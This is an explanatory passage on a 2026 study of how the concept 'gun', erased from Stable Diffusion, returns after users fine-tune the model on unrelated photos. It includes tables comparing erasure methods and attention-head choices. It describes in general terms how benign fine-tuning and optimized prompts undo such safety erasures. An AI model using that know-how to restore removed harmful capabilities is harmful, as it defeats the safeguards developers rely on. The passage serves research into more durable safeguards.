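A removed concept can return even when the new training data don't contain it. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used several published methods to erase the concept "gun" from the image generator Stable Diffusion. They then fine-tuned each edited model on four photographs of a dog, as a user might do to personalize it. The table shows how often test prompts for guns produced one after three common types of fine-tuning.

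| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

The methods with the lowest initial rates weren't always the most durable. Co-Erasing began at 0% and reached 14%, while UCE, which edits attention weights with a formula, rose by only 2 to 6 points. All the rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 test images, so small differences mean little.

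The two-layer model doesn't explain this recovery, because being able to draw guns doesn't help a model draw a particular dog. Most of these erasures were also made by training against the concept, not by projecting out a direction. Li and colleagues suggest that some attention heads tend to keep or regain their original behaviour during fine-tuning, so an erasure that depends on changing those heads is easily undone.

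SHACE is designed to keep an erased concept from coming back after fine-tuning. It first fine-tunes the original model on unrelated subjects and finds the attention heads whose outputs change least in direction and size. It then erases the concept by changing other parts of the model, keeping the weights of the 30 most stable heads fixed. ResAlign instead simulates later fine-tuning while it erases the concept.

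Li and colleagues tested whether the choice of heads matters. Each cell shows the rate before DreamBooth fine-tuning, followed by the rate after it.

| Heads held fixed | Ordinary prompts | Prompts optimized to recover the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 34% | 4% → 44% |
| 30 most stable | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |
| 30 at random | 2% → 4% | 34% → 42% |
| 30 least stable | 0% → 4% | 28% → 38% |

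Holding some heads fixed clearly made the erasure last longer. But on ordinary prompts, random or even unstable heads worked as well as stable ones. On the optimized prompts, the stable heads gave much lower rates, but most of that difference existed before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the rates rose by 6 points for stable heads, 8 for random ones and 10 for the least stable. The results support limiting which heads an erasure may change, but only weakly support the explanation based on stability.

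SHACE also held up after fine-tuning on a person or a vase, and under two types of fine-tuning that the researchers hadn't used to choose the heads. These tests all used subjects unrelated to guns. Li and colleagues don't guarantee that it will hold up if someone fine-tunes the model on pictures of the erased concept itself, which they describe as an unsolved problem for all methods that erase concepts by editing weights.
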